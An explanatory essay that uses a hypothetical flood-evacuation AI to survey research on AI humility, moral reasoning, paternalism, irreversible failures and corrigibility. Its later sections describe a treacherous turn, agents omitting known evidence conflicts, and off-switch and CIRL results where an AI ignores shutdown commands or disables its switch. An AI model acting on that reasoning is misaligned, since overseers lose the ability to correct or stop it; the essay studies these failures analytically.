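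An AI that runs the evacuation is itself a party to disputes about it. When the bus driver disputes its list of empty houses, he is questioning the AI's own judgment. A test in which the AI mediates between strangers is weak evidence of how it would handle that. Johnson and colleagues recommend testing AIs on dilemmas they might face themselves, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request.

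### Whether AI agents admit what they don't know

Intellectual humility is easier to test when there is a correct answer. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions on which the evidence conflicted. In some, the agent was given two passages that contradicted each other. In others, it had to search the web or do calculations, and was likely to find evidence against a false belief it held confidently. They tested five combinations of a language model and the software that lets it use tools, with models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

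The researchers recorded whether the agent noticed the conflict, whether it acted on it, such as by searching again, and whether it admitted doubt when its answer was wrong. Across the combinations of agents and tests, the fitted share of wrong answers that admitted doubt fell from about 38% at the lowest accuracy to under 10% at the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was very good at noticing conflicts on one web-search test, but its wrong answers often didn't mention them. Similarly, the town's AI could notice that the bus counts don't match its list of empty houses, then give the council the list without mentioning the mismatch.

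Agents could express doubt when the researchers added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. With this instruction, GPT-5 admitted doubt in 60.7% of its wrong answers on a set of multi-step questions, up from 1.6%, but its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary training and scoring discourage such admissions, because a confident guess is sometimes right and "I don't know" earns no credit.

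The rise in admissions is less impressive than it looks because the measure covers only wrong answers. An agent that expressed doubt about everything would score 100%. An evacuation AI that marked every house on its list as doubtful would help the driver no more than one that marked none. Stronger models are now available and may behave differently, but the study gives no reason to assume that humility improves with accuracy.

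### Wise words and wise choices

Language models are good at sounding wise. In *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), models completed a questionnaire about five virtues 44 times. They averaged 90.4 out of 100 on practical wisdom, their best result, and 76.9 on temperance, their worst. A model that has read a lot of moral philosophy can presumably recognise the answer a wise person would give, but that doesn't establish that it would act that way in an emergency such as a flood.

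Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, studied the language of moral reasoning in more than 600 answers that 13 models gave to six classic dilemmas, including whether to steal food and whether to divert a runaway trolley. Other models sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with roughly 20% of people's. About half of people's answers fall into the fourth stage, which is mainly about following society's rules.

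The models also used much the same moral language for every dilemma. The average stage was 5.28 for the stolen food and 5.61 for the trolley. Kasat and colleagues conclude that the models aren't adapting their reasoning to the problem. That conclusion is too strong, because a stage describes the kind of reason someone gives, not how carefully they have looked at the case. A judge can apply one principle to six cases and still consider each one carefully.

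More worryingly, the researchers found that a few models justified their choices with universal principles but chose actions that the researchers associated with lower stages. GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout were among the worst. For most models, justifications and choices broadly matched. The mismatch also depends on how the researchers assigned actions to stages, and the same action can follow from very different reasons. Still, the finding is a reason not to judge an AI's decision by the quality of its explanation.

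Piran's *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (2026) proposes a more direct test of decisions. A panel of specialists, affected people and ethical or institutional reviewers first decides which recommendations are acceptable at each stage of a scenario and which new facts should matter. The AI then receives new information in stages. It should change its recommendation when an important fact requires it and keep a sound recommendation when someone merely presses harder, but it gets no credit for sticking to a bad one.

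In the test's flood scenario, the driver's report of a light in the end house should change the AI's advice about the gate, but the mayor's third phone call shouldn't. If the panel had required the AI to ask whether anyone was home, an AI that advised opening the gate without asking would fail even if the streets turned out to be empty. This sensibly separates judgment from luck. But the AI only gives advice in this test, and Piran has not yet shown that high scores predict better decisions.

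### Serving people's present wants

An AI also needs some idea of what its good judgment is for. The simplest answer is to do whatever people want. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* tests this answer by imagining that ants had got humans to serve them. The humans do what the ants want, as the ants themselves understand it.

In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters far better than any ant could. Then the ants begin to die in large numbers. The humans have never studied disease, because no ant could have wanted them to, and they keep helping the survivors with the usual tasks while colonies collapse.

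Other memoirs give the humans a little more freedom. In one, they study in their spare time and identify a fungus, but still do only their old tasks for the ants. In another, they are allowed to give the ants information but not to intervene, and they cannot explain infectious disease to an ant. In a third, they are allowed to act on what they have learned, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal, and again many colonies die.

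Letting the humans act freely can be worse. In one memoir, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the ant colonies to spear them. The ants can't object because they can't conceive of an anteater farm.

A town could have the first problem without any superintelligence. Suppose the people on the low-lying streets ask for higher flood walls every year, and the AI builds excellent ones. It has calculated that within thirty years the river will rise above any wall the town can afford, but it doesn't tell them because nobody asked. The AI has served the residents badly even though it satisfied every request.

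Unlike the ants, the residents could understand the forecast if the AI told them. Conitzer accepts that his argument applies to an AI as far above people as people are above ants, and he also considers less extreme possibilities. One AI might surpass people at engineering but understand the world less well in other ways. Another might be far more intelligent than people but have no access to what it is like to be human. Both resemble a socially weak AI, which needs to learn from the residents as well as explain things to them.

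### The danger of paternalism

In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. The decision is controversial even within the council, and nobody can ask the ants. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that understood physics would be very different from real ants. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

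An AI that looked past people's present wants could become a council of this kind. If the woman's father fully understands the danger and says he would rather stay in his own bed, the AI might still conclude that a calmer and better-informed version of him would choose the hospital. No refusal could prove it wrong, because it could treat each one as more evidence that he isn't yet calm or well informed.

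The retired couple, by contrast, want to survive and are wrong about the water, so the AI can test its guess about what they would want by showing them the evidence. If they see it and still refuse, the guess was probably wrong. The AI can use this test whenever people can understand the facts in time, so the comparison with ants exaggerates the problem for most human decisions. The test doesn't work for choices that would change what people want. Ten years later, families might be glad of their choice whether they moved uphill or stayed.

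Johnson and colleagues want AI to learn wise ways of reasoning instead of a fixed set of "right" values. People disagree about values, and today's may be mistaken, so an AI that enforced them could hold back social progress. One strategy they mention is to lean towards inaction when an action might be harmful by any of several conflicting norms. But somebody still has to decide which strategies are wise, and that decision also involves values. Inaction can do harm too. For example, keeping a relief gate shut may flood a hospital.

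A socially weak AI has particular reason to distrust its guesses about what people would want if they knew more, because it is already poor at judging what they want now and can't check a hypothetical wish against anything they have done. It can at least make sure that somebody asks people what they want. The town, for example, has spent the whole evening working out how to move the woman's father without asking him whether he wants to go.

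## How misreading people can lead to late, irreversible failures

The town can still ask the woman's father whether he wants to leave, as long as the water hasn't reached him. Many mistakes about people can also be corrected, because somebody notices, apologises and does better next time. A mistake is far more dangerous if it stays hidden until an AI controls a great deal and then does damage that nobody can repair.

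### Late failures and irreversible failures

A failure is *late* if it first appears after people have given an AI so much authority, or become so dependent on it, that they can't easily do without it. A failure can be late without being irreversible, and vice versa.

Suppose that in its tenth year the AI moves the flood shelter from the school to a sports hall, which is warmer and closer. Hardly anyone comes, because families expect to find their relatives at the school. For ten years the AI had misread why people went to the shelter, and no one knew. But the council moves the shelter back the next day, so the town has only one uncomfortable night.

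Now suppose the AI makes a mistake on its first night, when it controls only the text messages. It tells the retired couple that the water will reach their door at midnight, because it expects a precise time to persuade them to leave. They take the message as permission to stay until eleven, but the road floods at ten and they drown. Their deaths are irreversible, but the failure comes early enough that when the council drops the AI the next morning, the bus drivers still know how to evacuate the town without it.

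The argument about socially weak AI concerns failures that are both late and irreversible. No AI has yet caused such a catastrophe, so the argument rests on reasoning, mathematical models and indirect evidence.

### From one town to forty

In its first few years the AI runs the buses and the drains, and evacuations go faster than before. Its list of empty houses, which relies on phone signals, is accurate because in an ordinary flood the people who stay keep using their phones to complain, film the water or ask when it will stop. The AI has learned to treat a house with no phone activity as empty, which is an assumption about people that nobody wrote down or thinks of as one.

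Neighbouring towns adopt the same AI because one AI can lower the flood peak for everyone by coordinating the relief gates along the whole river. By the tenth year it runs forty towns and controls their gates.

Meanwhile, human checks on the AI weaken. Wardens who knocked on the doors of houses listed as empty kept finding nobody at home, so the councils stopped paying them. The officers who used to open the gates by hand have retired. Their successors approve several hundred of the AI's plans a year and have never seen one go badly wrong. The towns have lost the ability to manage a flood by themselves, although nobody decided that they should.

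Then a storm cuts off the power along the river. Residents who mean to stay switch off their phones to save the battery for an emergency call. The AI mistakes these frightened people for people who have left. The low streets lose power first, so phones there are switched off first, and those streets are also usually the first to empty. The AI's prediction seems to be coming true, and at nine o'clock it opens the gates in twelve towns to protect a hospital downstream.

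A mistake can't be corrected in time if the harm becomes permanent before people can discover the mistake, decide what to do and do it. Suppose the low streets fill in 20 minutes. A bus driver sees a light in a window after 10 minutes and needs another 15 to reach someone with the authority to intervene, and the gate takes 10 to close, so correction takes 35 minutes. If only one town were flooding, boats from the next town might make up for the delay, but they aren't available when the next town is flooding too.

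This chain of events could stop at any point. A council might have kept its wardens, or the AI might have been unable to open a gate until someone had walked down the street. People who find the story implausible usually have safeguards like these in mind, but the safeguards would help only if the towns had them in place on the night.

### Why good early results may not warn anyone

One common objection, which the academic John Danaher called the safety test objection, is that engineers can test an AI in a restricted setting before they release it. Yudkowsky answers it in Arbital's *Context disaster* by comparing the tests to random draws from a barrel. The draws give statistical guarantees about that barrel, but they are evidence about a second barrel only if there is reason to think the two are alike. An AI with more ability or control than it had during testing is in some respects a second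 barrel.

Yudkowsky gives three reasons why good behaviour might not carry over:

- The AI's options widen. A weak AI that wants to produce smiles can do so only by being helpful, while a stronger one could also give people heroin.
- The AI deceives its makers. In what he calls a *treacherous turn*, it realises that its goals differ from theirs and behaves well until they can't stop it.
- The AI works so much harder on a problem that some part of it behaves in a strange way that no test ever triggered.

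The town's AI doesn't deceive anyone, but it did gain more options. When it controlled only the buses, wrongly listing a house as empty might leave a household without a lift, but a neighbour could still knock on the door. Once it also controlled the gates, the same error could drown the household.

In *Context disaster*, Yudkowsky also makes an argument about evidence, using a story about a con man. Someone is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that a con man could use to steal ten billion from you. You can't reassure yourself by asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday, since an honest donor and a con man would both hand them over. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first.

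The same reasoning applies when nobody is lying. Past floods in which people kept their phones on can't show whether the AI understands why people go quiet.

Still, Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for an AI's goals than for its mistakes about people, because the AI has its own reasons to correct those mistakes. The towns' problem is therefore easier to solve than a treacherous turn, provided the evidence needed to correct the mistake arrives in time.

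Defenders of gradual deployment expect warning before a serious failure, because an AI that gains authority in small steps should make small mistakes before large ones. Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose each town using the AI has a 1% chance per year of a flood with a long power cut. A single town has about a 90% chance of avoiding such a flood for ten years, so ten good years there reveal almost nothing about how the AI would handle one. But if forty towns use the AI and their floods are independent, the chance that they all avoid one for ten years is less than 2%, and the first town to suffer would warn the other thirty-nine.

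That warning depends on the towns not all being hit on the same night, which is a poor assumption for towns on one river. Somebody also has to investigate the first deaths instead of blaming bad luck, and the other towns have to be able to suspend the AI's control of their gates during the investigation. A cautious government could try the AI on several separate rivers and at first let it control the gates in only a few towns.

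Even a small yearly risk adds up if the towns keep taking it. A 1% chance per year becomes about an even chance over 69 years. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a similar point about society as a whole, describing a "state of vulnerability" in which a catastrophe needs only a trigger. It counts pure malfunction among the dangers. Besides testing and monitoring, it recommends keeping highly advanced AI out of the settings where a loss of control would be most likely.

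### Whether a capable AI would notice

An AI capable of running forty towns ought to notice many of its own mistakes. In the storm, it could have compared the number of people who had supposedly left with the number of cars on the roads out of town, and the mismatch would have been obvious. This check works only if the AI has a second source of information that doesn't fail along with the phones, and if it treats a conflict between its sources as a reason to stop. Current agents sometimes notice such a conflict but leave it out of their answers.

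A more intelligent AI would do better, but even a superintelligence would make some mistakes. Intelligence can't supply information that nobody has collected, such as which household's departure would lead the rest of the street to leave. People also give more capable systems more to do. An AI that makes half as many errors per decision but ten times as many decisions will make five times as many errors, and some of the new decisions will be harder than the old ones. This is a good reason to expect errors from any AI, but not to expect that they will concern human motives or be catastrophic. A very intelligent AI might also be unusually good at recognising where it needs to look more closely.

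The AI could also run trials, but opening a gate on a dry day tests only the machinery, and an evacuation drill shows only what people do when they aren't afraid. A simple survey might have worked better here. If the AI had asked a hundred households what they would do in a flood without power, some would surely have mentioned saving their batteries. But somebody, or the AI itself, would first have had to think of asking about a power cut.

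### The off-switch game

The most natural safeguard is to have the AI ask a person before it acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when an AI would have its own reasons to ask.

In their game, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure whether this action is. The person can't write down everything she wants, but she can judge this action.

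If the person who can switch the robot off always judges correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision, because she allows good actions and stops bad ones. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, it does strictly better by waiting. Its uncertainty makes her decision valuable, so no one has to order it to leave the switch alone. A random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning, would have no such value because it would be no more likely when the action is bad.

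Suppose the AI is considering opening a relief gate. With probability 0.8 the street is empty and opening the gate is worth +10. With probability 0.2 someone is still there and opening it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

The AI could instead ask the duty officer. Suppose the officer makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the street is empty or not. The gate then opens on an empty street with probability 0.8 × (1 − e) and on an occupied one with probability 0.2 × e, so asking is worth

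0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

If the officer never errs, asking is worth 8, twice as much as acting immediately. Asking remains better as long as the officer errs less than a third of the time.

If the officer's true error rate is 0.1, asking is worth 6.8. But if the AI believes the rate is 0.4, it calculates that asking is worth only 3.2. That is less than the 4 from not asking, so it opens the gate without asking. On average, this decision leaves the town 2.8 worse off, even though the AI is trying to do what is best for the town.

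The AI could easily arrive at such an estimate. Suppose it reviews ten of the officer's past decisions. One was a real mistake. In three others, the officer disagreed with the AI and was right because he knew something missing from its records. If the AI treats its records as the truth, it counts four mistakes in ten. Its faulty model of people then leads it both to misjudge who is at home and to distrust the officer, who could have corrected it.

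Even if the AI judged the officer's reliability correctly, it could still fail to ask him because it was too sure of its list. Suppose it knows that he is wrong 10% of the time but puts the chance that someone is at home at 2% instead of 20%. Acting at once then seems worth 9.4 and asking 8.78, so it again opens the gate without asking. With an officer this reliable, the AI will ask only if it puts the chance that someone is at home above 1 in 19, or about 5%.

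Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate both conditions with a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch, because it knows quite well what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing it. They warn that an overconfident AI will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Making an AI far less certain than the evidence warrants doesn't solve the problem, because the AI then makes worse choices, and the loss grows with the number of options available.

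They also assume that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. This makes the officer more reliable when the stakes are high than a fixed error rate would, though perhaps no more reliable than an officer would be in a real emergency. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might hold.

### What the AI and the officer can each see

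In the storm, the AI knows the river forecast better than the officer does, and the officer may have heard about the light in the window. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when each side sees only part of what is happening, an AI may have reason to disable its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational. The officer might make the best possible decision with what he knows and still do worse than the AI would. Simple attempts to encourage deference can also have the opposite effect. If the person is rational and sees everything, the AI can always defer safely, which is a reason to give the officer the AI's forecast as well as an off switch.

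*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* relaxes other assumptions of the game. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a family of games in which an AI learns what a person wants by working with them. An AI is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down.

Suppose the game lasts for 100 rounds, and one action is worth −1 and another +1. The robot proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot has now learned that this action is bad, but if it shuts down, it can't try the other one in the remaining 99 rounds. Its best move is to ignore the command, do nothing for a round and then propose the other action. As a simple fix, the post suggests letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down". If the person could have said "wait" but says "shut down", the robot can conclude that it has nothing useful left to offer.

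Asking also takes people's time. The post describes a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug, which would be safe but nearly useless. In the worked case, asking an officer who errs 10% of the time is worthwhile only if the burden of the question is less than 2.8. If forty towns send questions on the same night, when they most need the safeguard, each officer has less time for every answer and will probably make more mistakes.

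### When the AI's model is wrong from the start

All these calculations assume that the AI's hypotheses about what people want include the true one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen if they don't.

In his example, an action is worth +2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. The AI usually has the right reward function, but one time in ten a programmer has reversed a sign, so that it values the harmful case at +54. The faulty AI will take the action whatever the person says. In 5% of cases, the AI is faulty and the action harms the person. These cases lower the person's average outcome by 2.5, which is more than the remaining cases can raise it.

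Adding a shutdown command doesn't help. The faulty AI regards the action as good for everybody, so nothing the person says could persuade it to stop. Carey's AI assumes that people choose correctly more than 99% of the time, but it has no hypothesis under which shutting down is right, so it has to treat the command as one of their rare mistakes.

Carey then considers an AI that engineers have hard-coded to shut down on command. The person can now order a safe alternative worth 1 and shut the AI down if it disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. But the AI will avoid situations where the command works if it can. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it has no fault. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing is better, but then any small advantage, such as finding another use for the button's parts, is enough to make it disable the button.

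He concludes that a shutdown command should depend on one small part that engineers can check, rather than on all the AI's beliefs about people being correct. For a relief gate, that part could be a lock that two officers have to open on site. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a related approach in software. It separates the safety rewards from the task reward and ranks them so that the safety rewards rule out an action before the AI considers how useful it is. Measures like these protect the officers' ability to stop the AI, but someone still has to realise that it should be stopped.

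An AI that defers to people only because it is unsure what they want has less reason to defer as it learns. Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once the AI has learned everything it can about what people want, it learns nothing new from their objections. An AI that expects to reach that point may resist being switched off before then, so that it can finish learning and act. A comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of an AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it may conclude that you are embarrassed by your plain tastes.

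Defenders of the approach answer that an AI that has learned people's wishes correctly is right to ignore a mistaken command. They add that an AI that starts by considering every possible set of wishes should end up with the right one. This reply is fair if evidence can settle what people want, but a hundred more refused invitations can't reveal whether the shy woman wants to go to parties. If the AI has the wrong idea of how people choose, more evidence may even make it more certain of the wrong answer. An AI that remains unsure may also stop asking if it decides that no answer would settle the question. It will then average over the remaining possibilities and act on the result.

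No AI has learned everything it can, and none may for a long time, so uncertainty could be a useful stopgap while researchers improve the AI's model of people. But an AI could stop deferring before then if it thinks that people have nothing more to tell it. It may also have other sources of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out a condition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raised, which is that an AI that could get the same information elsewhere might prefer to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and only then decide.

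### What waiting is worth

Economists have a way to calculate how much caution an irreversible decision deserves. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that someone might develop or preserve. Someone who preserves a valley can still build a dam there next year, but once the dam is built, they can't get the valley back if it turns out to have been worth more. Preserving the valley for now therefore has extra value, because it leaves time to learn which choice is better.

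Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. Economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*, or loosely option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the decision-maker is uncertain, can't undo the commitment and has a chance to learn more.

In the gate example, opening the gate at once is worth 4. Waiting for an answer that is certain to be right is worth 8 minus the loss from the delay, so waiting is better if that loss is less than 4.

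The limit is this high because a mistake can't be undone. Suppose we could drain the street and fully compensate everyone in it, so that opening the gate by mistake did only 3 units of harm instead of 20. Opening it at once would then be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.4, and waiting for a certain answer would be better only if the delay did less than 0.6 units of harm.

An AI that misreads people may also underestimate the value of waiting. Option value gives an AI reason for caution only if it recognises how much it doesn't know. If it estimates only a 2% chance that someone is at home, it calculates that a certain answer would save 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. It will then refuse to wait if the delay means a loss of 1, although waiting would actually be worth up to 4.

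Waiting can do irreversible harm too, as it would if the hospital flooded. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, also points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. In the flood, the AI learns nothing by waiting half an hour unless someone uses the time to look. Sometimes a small, reversible step is better than either waiting or acting in full. If the AI opened the gate a few centimetres, the people still at home would get wet carpets, but their shouting would reveal that they were there.

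### Whether institutions can undo the damage

Governments and courts regularly reverse bad decisions. The towns could close the gates, dismiss the AI and rebuild the streets. These steps wouldn't bring back people who have drowned, but they could stop the failure from spreading if the councils still have the authority to overrule the AI, staff who can do its work and enough reliable information to see what went wrong.

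They may also keep an AI they know to be flawed. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), technologies often become hard to replace more because of sunk costs, organisational routines and the need to coordinate with others than because they are better. If one town left the shared flood plan, it might send its water into the next town. Even if all forty councils wanted a different system, each might wait for another to move first.

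There is also reason to expect institutions to respond badly. If warnings reach only people without power, and those with power are busy or think the concern exaggerated, a moderately capable AI could do enormous damage. Many stories of AI catastrophe instead pit a brilliant machine against reasonably competent people, perhaps to persuade sceptics that even competent people could lose. The argument about poor institutional responses usually concerns AIs with bad goals, unlike the one that runs the towns, but it applies to both. For example, a council that ignores two complaints about wrongly listed houses could fail to catch the error even if the AI is not superintelligent.

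An AI that is only moderately capable, however, is less likely to cause harm that no one survives, and a serious near miss could frighten organisations into being more careful. The towns could benefit from a near miss only if it came before the great storm and they recognised it as one.

*Lock-in* is a still more lasting failure. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains that the term is hard to define because a society may stay on a course it could leave if nobody with the power to change it wants to. Forethought therefore favours a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They consider a feature of society locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards.

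Rulers have so far found it hard to make their choices permanent, partly because they die and their successors want different things. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this limit. A dominant government could build an AI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and army, store copies in several places and regularly check later versions against the original. If the original misunderstood why people accept or resist authority, those checks would preserve the misunderstanding. This scenario is speculative and requires far more power than forty towns could give an AI. But *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that people who entrench their power for a short period can use that time to entrench it for longer.

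Beliefs can become locked in without a ruler imposing them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who consult one AI while it learns from them. Each person makes their own observations, tells the AI what they believe and takes its report into account. They treat the AI as an independent source, although its report partly repeats their own opinion, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence and passes it on.

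Whether the truth wins depends on three numbers. If

number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

then the group becomes confident of something false, even though everyone keeps making honest observations. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth. Trust here is the weight one side gives to the other's belief compared with its own. With 100 people and a trust of 0.05 on both sides, the product is 0.25, and the group gets it right. With a trust of 0.2 the product is 4, and it gets stuck on a false belief.

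In this way, the towns could come to believe that the low streets always empty in time. The AI reports that they do, residents repeat it, and the AI takes their confidence as confirmation. Qiu and colleagues also found that people's messages to GPT models became less varied in content after some new versions came out, though variety sometimes increased. That fits the idea of a feedback loop, but it doesn't show that people adopted false beliefs, let alone permanent ones.

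The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of people. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that both could pull a group back towards the truth. The warden who knocked on doors once did this fact-checking for the towns, and she would have found the shopkeeper at home with his phone switched off.
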